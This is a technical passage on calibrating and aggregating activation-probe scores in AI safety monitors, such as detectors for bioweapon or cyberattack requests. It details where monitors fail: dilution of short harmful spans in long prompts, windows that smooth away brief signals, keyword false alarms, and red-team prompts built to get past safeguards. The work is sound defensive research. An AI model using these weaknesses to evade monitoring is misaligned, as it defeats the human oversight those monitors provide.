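Researchers often write the result directly as a probability. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines its linear baseline for detecting hallucinated answers as $\hat p = \sigma(w^\top u)$, where $u$ is the activation and $w$ the probe's weights. This notation has some basis for a logistic-regression probe, because training fits the sigmoid of the logit to the labels of the training texts. But a probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred examples, can separate those texts almost perfectly, which pushes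 the logits to extremes that aren't justified for new texts.

For a difference-of-means vector, the sigmoid of the score can't be read as a probability, because the vector's length isn't chosen to produce one. If the operator halves the vector, the raw score falls from 6.5 to 3.25 and the sigmoid from 0.9985 to 0.963, although nothing about the token has changed.

Platt scaling corrects the score before applying the sigmoid. The operator collects labelled examples that the probe did not train on, and fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible:

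$$p = \sigma(a z + b)$$

With a slope of 1.2 and an offset of −3.6, the token's z-score of 3 gives $\sigma(1.2 \times 3 - 3.6) = \sigma(0) = 0.50$. The operator could get the same answer by fitting the raw score directly, with a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −5.2. A modest set of labels can be enough because there are only two numbers to fit, but the true relation between score and frequency has to be roughly S-shaped.

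Temperature scaling has just one number, a temperature $T$ above 0 that divides the score:

$$p = \sigma(s/T)$$

A high temperature pulls every output towards 0.5. At $T = 10$, the score of 6.5 gives 0.66. No temperature can bring it down to 0.5, because dividing a positive score by a positive temperature gives a positive result. Shen (2026) derives a related bound in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. If every confidence is above one half and the model is right less than half the time, the calibration error can't fall below one half minus the accuracy. Shen tested confidence that models stated in words, not activation scores, but the arithmetic is the same. For the small model Gemma3-1B on school science questions, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. The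 same limit can apply to a probe for a rare concept, since most tokens with positive logits may be false alarms.

Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and fits a staircase that never goes down. Suppose six tokens, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
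|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The staircase from isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but fitting it takes more labels than Platt scaling. Here it gives a probability of exactly 1 based on two tokens. It also leaves the operator with fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

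### What scaling does to the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and any strictly increasing function $g$ keeps that order:

$$S^+ > S^- \iff g(S^+) > g(S^-)$$

and ties stay ties, so AUROC is the same before and after. Z-scores, the sigmoid, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are all strictly increasing. Shen proves the matching result for thresholds: every set of cases that a threshold can select on the new scale is one that some threshold could already select on the old scale.

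Calibration therefore can't fix a probe that confuses doses with phone numbers. After Platt scaling on the science questions, one of Shen's models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a calibration error of only 0.022, meaning its confidence was close to its accuracy on average. But its AUROC was 0.522, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Clipping and isotonic regression can change AUROC because they create ties. Scaling each text by its own minimum and maximum can change it further, because a token with a low raw score in one text can then rank above a token with a high raw score in another.

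Rounding also creates ties. Many open-weight models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with no values between about 0.996 and 1. If the monitor computes the sigmoid in that format, the token's 0.9985 rounds to 1, as does the sigmoid of every raw score above about 6.2. Saving the raw score in a more precise format before scaling avoids this.

### When the concept is rarer than in the calibration data

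Platt scaling gave the token a probability of 0.50. If the operator fitted it on a set where half the tokens contain the concept, that probability holds only for text with the same balance. In real traffic, perhaps one token in a thousand contains the concept. Statisticians call this change in the base rate "prior shift".

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, address exactly this mismatch. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. With $\pi_0$ for the base rate in the calibration data and $\pi$ for the rate in use, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

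$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

For $p = 0.50$, $\pi_0 = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.001$, the odds fall from 1 to 1/999, and the probability becomes about 0.001. Higher scores shrink too:

| Probability on balanced data | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at one token in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

So an operator who wants to act on tokens that are more likely than not to contain the concept needs a threshold of 0.999 on the balanced scale, not 0.50. The correction subtracts about 6.9 from every logit, so it doesn't affect the ranking. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, for two classes, adjusting the logits is equivalent to moving the threshold, and that Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not adapt to a new base rate by themselves.

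The operator has to know both base rates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that $\pi_0$ must be the rate the probabilities reflect. This may differ from the rate in the training data. If a developer trains on unbalanced data but weights the rare class more heavily to compensate, the outputs behave as though the data were balanced.

When the base rate $\pi$ is unknown, software can estimate it from unlabelled scores. It averages the corrected probabilities, uses that average as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This method is unreliable for rare concepts: if false positives add half a percentage point to the average, an operator with a true rate of 0.1% will estimate 0.6%.

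The formula also assumes that only the share of tokens with the concept changes, while tokens with and without it score as they did in the calibration data. Researchers call this assumption label shift, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds its version of the correction on it. Concept datasets often violate it. If a language model wrote the texts without the concept as close counterparts to the texts with it, the two sets are probably harder to tell apart than texts with and without the concept in ordinary traffic.

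*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a case, with tree-based classifiers rather than probes, where correcting for the base rate did not improve calibration. The training data included artificial examples of the rare class, which changed more than the base rate. The expected calibration error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression on held-out data lowered the error to 0.026 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.835. An operator who doubts that only the base rate differs between the training data and real traffic has to label some of that traffic.

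### How to measure calibration

A reliability diagram groups tokens into bins by scaled score, for example 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, it plots the share of tokens that contain the concept against the mean score. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n_b$ of the $N$ tokens in bin $b$, mean score $\bar p_b$ and observed share $\bar y_b$,

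$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a bin with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75. The paper describes the gap of 0.17 as the bin's contribution to the ECE, but that is only right if the bin holds all the cases. If it holds a tenth of them, it contributes 0.017.

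This weighting makes ECE a poor guide for rare concepts. Suppose 99,900 of 100,000 tokens fall in the lowest bin, with a gap of 0.0005. The other 100 share a bin with a mean score of 0.9, but only ten of them contain the concept. The gap in that bin is 0.8, yet the ECE is about 0.0013, which looks excellent. The operator's threshold will probably fall in that bin's range, where the scores greatly overstate how often the concept is present.

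*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes adaptive bins, which concentrate where most predictions lie. For a rare concept, that is near zero, so choosing the bins this way doesn't necessarily help. It would be more useful to report the reliability of the high-scoring bins separately.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not:

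$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but the score depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate tokens that contain the concept from those that don't, so a high value alone doesn't show which is lacking. Its scale also depends on the base rate. Giving every token the base rate as its probability produces a Brier score of 0.25 on balanced data and about 0.001 when one token in a thousand contains the concept. A score of 0.01 would therefore be very good on balanced data, but about ten times worse than using the base rate when the concept is that rare.

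### Why token data make this hard

All these measures need labelled tokens, and positive ones are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, an annotator would need to label about 100,000 random tokens to find 100 that contain the concept. Annotators can save work by labelling mostly high-scoring tokens, because each bin of a reliability diagram is computed only from the labelled tokens in it. To calculate an overall ECE or Brier score, the operator then has to weight each bin by its share of tokens in real traffic.

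Labeling whole texts takes less work than labeling tokens, but the calibrated probability then describes the text a token comes from. If every token in an answer with a dose gets the label "dose", a probability of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the token comes from such an answer, not that the token is part of a dose.

*HalLoc* (2025) provides token-level labels for hallucinations in models that handle images and text. It argues that calibrating a yes-or-no detector is easier than calibrating the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary. That is plausible, but the labels cover only hallucination, so an operator monitoring another concept needs new labels.

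Tokens from the same answer also resemble each other, so they carry less information than their number implies. With $m$ tokens per answer and a correlation of $\rho$ between tokens in the same answer, $N$ tokens are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the operator labels 100 answers of 200 tokens each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the 20,000 tokens are worth about 960. An error bar that treats them as independent will be more than four times too narrow.

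If a random split puts tokens from the same answer in both the calibration and test sets, the calibration can look better on the test tokens than it would on new answers. Keeping each answer's tokens together when splitting the data avoids this problem. The same grouping is needed when resampling the data to estimate error bars.

A token's position also matters for calibration. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) compares the first token of a hallucinated passage with the tokens that follow it, using signals such as the entropy of the model's output, and finds that they differ. A single calibration curve for all tokens may therefore be wrong for the first hallucinated token, which is the most useful one to catch.

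### Measured calibration of activation probes

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained logistic-regression probes on four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to detect whether an answer to a medical question was correct. The training texts were in textbook style, and the test texts were in textbook, patient, clinical-note or colloquial style. Half of the answers were correct.

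| Style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The plain sigmoid was badly wrong in every style. One likely reason is that the probes had more weights (2,304 to 4,096) than training texts (about 800). On a question about p-values, one probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling made these less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

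The tests by Mishra and colleagues were too small to show whether Platt scaling was enough. After scaling, only one of 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, the level they treat as well calibrated. But each test had about 100 texts in ten bins, and with ten texts in each bin, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would give an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The remaining ECE of 0.135 may therefore be mostly noise. The small samples probably also explain part of isotonic regression's weaker results.

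*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. On 135 groups of problems, the probe had a Brier score of 0.204. About half the groups were positive, so always predicting the base rate would give 0.25, and the probe's score was only about 18% lower. A classifier based on the entropy of the model's output reached 0.214 without using activations.

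At the other extreme, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.000 and 0.010 in what it calls a small-scale analysis. If a probe separates machine-written from human-written text almost perfectly, nearly all its scores will be correct and close to 0 or 1, so the ECE will be tiny. Such a result is little evidence of how well calibrated probes are for concepts that overlap with ordinary text.

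Miscalibrated scores can be too high or too low. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) mostly gave scores that were too low relative to GPT-4o's reference labels. Calibration was particularly poor on two datasets. The paper attributes this to small bins for one and a failure to learn the concept for the other.

The medical and physics probes each give one probability per prompt or problem. Their figures may not hold for a monitor that scores every token as an answer is generated, because the base rate is lower and most token positions differ from the one used in training.

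### Comparing scores across concepts, layers and models

A score of 0.7 for "dose" and a score of 0.7 for "insult" may not be equivalent, though they can look it side by side on a dashboard. With min-max scaling, the match means only that each score is 70% of the way between its own two bounds. With percentiles, each score is higher than those of 70% of neutral tokens. The two scores are then equally unusual, but one probe may detect its concept far better than the other.

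Calibrated probabilities show which of two concepts is more likely to be present, if each is correct for the monitored traffic. Suppose calibration on balanced data gives a probability of 0.7 for a dose and 0.7 for an insult, but doses appear in 10% of monitored tokens and insults in 0.1%. After correction for these base rates, the probability is about 21% for the dose and 0.2% for the insult. Even correct probabilities don't measure a concept's intensity, so a 0.7 for anger and a 0.7 for joy don't mean that a text is as angry as it is joyful.

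Dot products also vary from layer to layer because the activations differ in length. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) scales its difference-of-means directions to a standard length to compare probes from 80 layers and six datasets. This removes the effect of the direction's length but not the differences in the activations, so each layer still needs its own neutral mean and standard deviation.

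The scale can shift even within one model and one concept. In the medical experiment, the researchers found the cut-off that maximised TPR minus FPR for each writing style. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. AUROC changed much less, from 0.81 for textbook style to between 0.68 and 0.73 for the others. The exact cut-offs are noisy, since each comes from 200 texts, but the difference between 0.97 and 0.04 is too large to ignore. A threshold set on textbook prose would perform differently on colloquial text.

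The direction of a signal can reverse between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found this with measures based on output probabilities, not activations. Absolute measures such as mean log-probability had opposite directions in Qwen and DeepSeek-Distill models, while several measures standardised within each response kept the same direction. For a concept monitor, though, standardising within a response causes the same problem as scaling each prompt by its own bounds. An answer with a dose in every sentence would have a high average, so its doses would no longer stand out. It is safer to recompute the neutral statistics and refit the calibration for each model, including updated versions of the same model.

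## Combining token scores over a passage

The clinic's answer raised an alarm when the monitor used the highest token score, but not when it used the average. The choice of aggregation rule can also change which of two responses is scored as more suspicious.

In an invented example, two responses have 200 tokens each, with scores scaled to between 0 and 1. The first is benign, but one token, part of a virus's name, scores 0.95, while the other 199 score 0.05. The second contains the concept, and 30 consecutive tokens score 0.70 and the remaining 170 score 0.05.

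| Aggregation rule | Benign response | Response with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Exponential moving average, highest value | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 16-token sliding mean, highest value | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Average of the 8 highest 16-token means | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Softmax weighting | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The maximum and softmax weighting both rank the benign response higher. The other rules rank this pair correctly but fail on other texts. For the softmax row, the raw scores are averaged, assuming sigmoid scaling, and the result is converted back to the 0-to-1 scale.

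### The mean and the maximum

With $s_t$ for the score of token $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens, the two simplest rules are

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_t s_t$$

The mean misses a short passage in a long text, as in Abdelwahab and colleagues' stories. If the 30 high-scoring tokens were part of a 2,000-token response, the mean would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, almost the same as the benign response's mean. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran into this problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They trained probes on a large Claude model to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% of the large model's compute.

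The maximum finds a short passage in a text of any length, but a single bad token is enough for a false alarm, and longer texts have more tokens. If each benign token has a chance $p$ of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If the per-token false alarm rate $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.2% for a 200-token response and 63% for a 100,000-token prompt. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller, but the chance still rises with length.

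Goldberg and colleagues' high-tail rule is a maximum with a threshold. It beat the mean, but their test sets did not consist mainly of benign texts that use the concept's vocabulary. Isolated spikes hurt performance much more on such texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Moving averages and sliding windows

Cunningham and colleagues' remedy was an exponential moving average (EMA), which mixes each new score with the average so far:

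$$E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad S = \max_t E_t$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.5 and training unchanged, the same probe weights gave both the mean score and the EMA score. The EMA probe performed between two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% of the large model's compute.

An $\alpha$ of 0.5 puts 94% of the weight on the last four tokens. In the example, the single spike reaches 0.50, which is below 0.70. But many names span several tokens, and two consecutive tokens at 0.95 would bring the EMA to 0.73. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the original two responses score 0.14 and 0.67.

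A sliding-window mean (SWiM) averages the last $M$ raw scores $z$ with equal weights:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad t \ge M$$

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later Anthropic system, uses this smoothing with a 16-token window. The benign response in the example would reach 0.70 only if 12 of the 16 tokens in a window scored 0.95.

That protection is a problem for the clinic because a dose takes up only a few tokens. The clinic's answer had scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.75 at "400 mg every". If the other 13 tokens in the window score 0.05, the mean is 0.18, and the patient reads the dose without anyone reviewing it. The formula also gives no score until the window is full, so the operator needs another rule for answers shorter than 16 tokens. Smoothing is better suited to concepts that take a sentence or more to express than to a dose, a phone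 number or a slur, which raises the score on only a few tokens.

The passage score also depends on whether the software applies the sigmoid before or after averaging. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to each token first, which limits any one token's influence. An average of raw scores has no such limit. For example, if one token in a 16-token passage has a raw score of 60 and the other 15 have −3, the mean raw score is 0.94 and its sigmoid is 0.72. Applying the sigmoid to each token first gives a mean of 0.11.

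### Softmax and attention weighting

Softmax weighting is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Each token's weight grows exponentially with its raw score:

$$S = \sum_t w_t z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The one high token in the benign response gets 64% of the weight, so softmax weighting has nearly the same problem as the maximum. The same formula would be close to a plain mean (0.06 and 0.21) if applied to the scaled scores, because $e^{0.95}$ is only about two and a half times $e^{0.05}$.

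An attention probe separates the two jobs. It learns one vector that gives each token its score and a second that decides how much the token counts:

$$S = \frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}\,(v^\top h_t)}{\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation, $v$ is the value vector and $q$ is the query vector. Each query and value vector pair is a head, and a probe can add up several heads. In principle, the probe can learn to give little weight to a virus's name in a crossword clue even though the name scores high.

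An attention probe needs data to learn which tokens matter. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared a one-head attention probe with a linear probe on mean activations and found that the attention probe had a much lower AUROC. When positive texts are rare, the probe gets little training signal about which tokens distinguish them, but balancing the labels didn't remove the gap. Attention probes did better on the open-weight model Gemma-2 9B, where *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a median AUROC of 0.98 for them and 0.95 for logistic regression. Those probes also had a small neural network before the attention step, so the token weighting may not account for all of the improvement.

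### Texts much longer than the training texts

The Google paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It trained them mostly on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories.

They write that they replaced the softmax in the attention probe because it over-triggers on long contexts, but their results show the opposite error. At the threshold they chose, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed about 88% of long attacks. Over-triggering is plausible, because a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to combine a large attention weight with a high score, and one such token can dominate the average.

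Dilution, which the researchers also mention, explains the misses better. Suppose an attack is 50 tokens long, and each of its tokens gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets 89% of the total weight. In a prompt of a million tokens, it gets only 0.7%, even though the probe still weights each attack token 148 times as heavily as an ordinary one.

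Their MultiMax probe takes the highest value for each head and adds the heads together:

$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t\, v_h^\top y_t$$

where $y_t$ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. No amount of surrounding code can dilute a maximum. The danger of false alarms in long texts returns, however, and one version with 20 heads flagged most of the long harmless prompts.

The probe they selected limits the attention to short windows. Within each window of ten tokens it computes an attention-weighted mean, and then it takes the highest window:

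$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad S = \max_t \bar v_t$$

where $v_j$ is the token's value, $\alpha_j$ its attention weight and $w$ the window length. A token now competes for weight with nine others instead of a million. With equal weights, the invented responses would score 0.14 and 0.70. If the virus name gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of its neighbours, though, the benign response scores 0.82. The window prevents dilution, but whether it also stops a single word from raising an alarm depends on the attention weights the probe has learned.

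On a combined error measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the selected probe scored 2.6%, plain attention 3.5% and the mean 6.2%. Also training plain attention on long prompts lowered its error to 2.4%, slightly below the selected probe's, but took 22 times as much compute. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the better ones, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The best of these also relied on maxima over tokens and performed about as well as the selected probe.

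Nobody outside Google can repeat these tests on Gemini. In the Gemma experiments, where training and test texts came from the same sources, the selected design had no advantage over plain attention. An operator whose inputs are no longer than the training texts therefore has little reason to prefer the selected design.

### Scoring a response before it is finished

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, count the mean, softmax and attention probes among those that need the full text. That is how researchers usually evaluate them, but software can update all three after every token. For attention, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* derives the update

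$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(v_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}$$

where $A_n$ is the average after $n$ tokens, $s_{n+1}$ the new token's attention score, $v_{n+1}$ its value, and $Z_{n+1}$ the sum of all exponentials so far. The software keeps two numbers per head and can discard the activations.

What differs is whether the score can fall again after the gate has acted on it.

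| Rule | Score during generation | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Can fall later | Sum and count |
| Softmax, attention | Can fall later | Weighted average and total weight |
| Maximum, MultiMax | Never falls | Highest score so far, per head |
| Highest EMA | Never falls | Current average and highest so far |
| Highest window mean | Never falls, starts with the first full window | Recent scores and highest mean so far |
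| Top-K windows | Never falls, starts after K windows | Recent scores and the K highest means |
| Last token of the finished text | Exists only at the end | Nothing |

If the 30 high-scoring tokens open the response, the running mean is 0.70 after 30 tokens and 0.15 at the end. If the benign response opens with the virus name, its running mean after one token is 0.95. An operator who sets a threshold on finished responses and then checks the running mean at every token will therefore get more false alarms than expected. If the score never falls as tokens are added, checking at every token flags the same finished responses as checking once at the end.

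Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used a running maximum because its detector had to stop responses midway, and a service can't undo that decision. The detector was a separate language model rather than a probe. Training on the maximum alone was unstable because it corrected only the highest-scoring token, so the researchers moved gradually during training between scoring every position separately and using the running maximum.

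Some rules can be applied only once the passage is complete. Cunningham and colleagues tested a suffix probe, which appends a question about whether the input contains harmful biological information and reads the activation at the last token of that question. It did about as well as the EMA probe but used an estimated 3% of the large model's compute, compared with 0.1% for the EMA probe. Both probes were tested on prompts, which are complete before the model answers.

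### Training and scoring at different positions

An aggregation rule can also fail because the probe was trained on a different kind of activation from the ones it scores. The open-source library *lmprobe* trains on the last token of each text by default. For live monitoring, its documentation suggests still training on the last token but using the maximum score over all tokens.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested that combination. With directions fitted at the last token, the maximum over tokens did worse than the last token alone in all six cases, and lost up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 20 domains:

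| Activation or score used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean of response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean of all tokens, including the prompt | 0.853 |

In Goldberg and colleagues' tests, the last token was the worst choice. Both results can be right, because compliance with a request is a property of the whole response, and the last token can attend to all of it. A joyful phrase in the middle of an essay may leave little trace at the end. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* cautions that its result shows only that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other tokens. Directions fitted on all tokens might do better.

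The library lets the user pool either activations or scores. For a mean and a linear probe, both give the same raw score:

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(w^\top h_t + b\big)$$

Taking the maximum of the token scores can give a different result from taking the maximum of the activations and then scoring it. In its formulas, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) applies the maximum to the activations, taking the largest value of each entry across tokens. Two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1). With weights of (1, 1), each token scores 1 but the combined vector scores 2. Two papers that both report "max pooling" may therefore have tested different rules.

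### Why sensitive words cause false alarms

He and colleagues studied probes for detecting misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. Experts in these fields ordinarily use the same terms that an attacker would use in a harmful request. Each training label applies to a whole exchange between user and assistant. If a pathogen's name appears in most of the harmful exchanges, a probe can easily fit the labels by raising the score at that name.

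Earlier training sets already contained a lot of benign expert text, and the false alarms persisted. He and colleagues therefore blame the aggregation rule used in training as well as the data. The SWiM probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t \propto e^{\bar z_t}$$

where $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\ell$ the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. In a harmful exchange, windows that already score high get most of the weight. The probe can satisfy the loss with one very confident window and learn nothing from the rest.

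Their alternative averages the $K$ highest window means before computing the loss:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t$$

where $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of those windows and $K$ is 8. They describe this as requiring several windows to support a prediction together. But the windows overlap. One token belongs to 16 of them, and eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, so a single word can fill all eight places. In the invented example, the top-8 rule gives exactly the same scores as the highest window. Its benefit more likely comes from training, where it spreads the correction evenly over eight windows. The deployed monitor doesn't use the top-8 average anyway; it smooths the window means with an EMA that gives each new one a weight of 0.1.

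The second change, Segment Variance Regularization (SegVar), penalises uneven scores in benign exchanges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SegVar}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the window scores, weighted by $p_t$. Four windows at −3 have a penalty of 0. If one of them rises to 5, the penalty is about 15, which the training multiplies by 0.01. He and colleagues say that this encourages agreement between neighbouring tokens, but the formula takes no account of position, and shuffling the windows wouldn't change it. They leave harmful exchanges out of the penalty because real evidence can come in several separate places. Including them lowered the results.

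They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with larger Qwen3 models as a check. The probes read all layers at once. There were three groups of tests:

| Domain | Texts with the concept | Texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7,000 attacks, plus violating conversations from an in-house set (Bio-Conv) | 11,000 ordinary chats, plus permitted Bio-Conv conversations |
| Chemistry | 895 prompts from red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards | 3,127 science questions and chemistry chats, plus 974 other chats |
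| High-stakes situations | Six public test sets | The same six sets |

Their main measure was log-space AUROC, the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On the biology tests, the results in percent were:

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
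|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 56.5 | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| SWiM | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| SWiM with SegVar | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Top-8 windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Top-8 windows with SegVar | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the top-8 objective. Ordinary AUROC on Llama rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, because it gives little weight to the low false-positive rates where the methods differ.

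The paper's headline figure is a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, relative to strong streaming baselines. This reads like a relative gain, but it may be in percentage points, because the paper's 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC is a difference in points (82.15 minus 65.35). If the baseline true-positive rate were 40%, for example, a relative gain would raise it to about 54%, while a gain in points would raise it to about 76%.

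The new method's advantage was largest on Bio-Conv, which outsiders can't check. On Llama, it scored 68.3% there, while the next best probe, which used plain softmax weighting, scored 53.5%. On Gemma, the same two probes scored almost the same, at 74.0% and 73.1%. In chemistry, the full method beat SWiM by less than three points on each of the three main models. For Llama, that margin is about the size of the variation between training runs.

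On the high-stakes sets, simpler rules often performed better. On MT Samples, a set of medical texts, attention reached 90.3% with Llama, compared with 79.9% for the new method. He et al. point out that these texts average about 300 tokens, against 3,000 in the chemical and biological exchanges, and that the concept is defined more loosely. They also compared settings on the test sets and used the best ones for the main results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated.

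A separate test checked whether the probes react to keywords. A language model placed 64 sensitive biological terms in harmless contexts such as crossword clues, typo corrections and geography questions. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and the researchers kept only the 448 it judged clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests, and so did a fully separate classifier that reads the text itself. The new method beat SWiM by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but another probe came first on both models. The new method's gains were larger elsewhere, so this result only weakly supports the claim that its objective stops probes from reacting to keywords.

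SWiM raised a false alarm when a novelist asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too close to a real disease, and the new method didn't. But most probes, including the new one, flagged players who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a virus. Long expert conversations also remain difficult, because sensitive terms in sentence after sentence raise the score of every window. No averaging rule can separate these conversations from sustained harmful intent, but better token scores might. In chemistry, reading the output of the feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream raised log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points, more than changing the training objective did.

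### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A window forgets everything outside it. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that Page published in 1954 for detecting a lasting change in a sequence, has no fixed length:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_t \ge h$$

Scores above the slack $k$ raise the sum, and scores below it lower the sum. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long harmless opening can't offset high scores later in the passage. In the classical version, the increment $s_t - k$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before.

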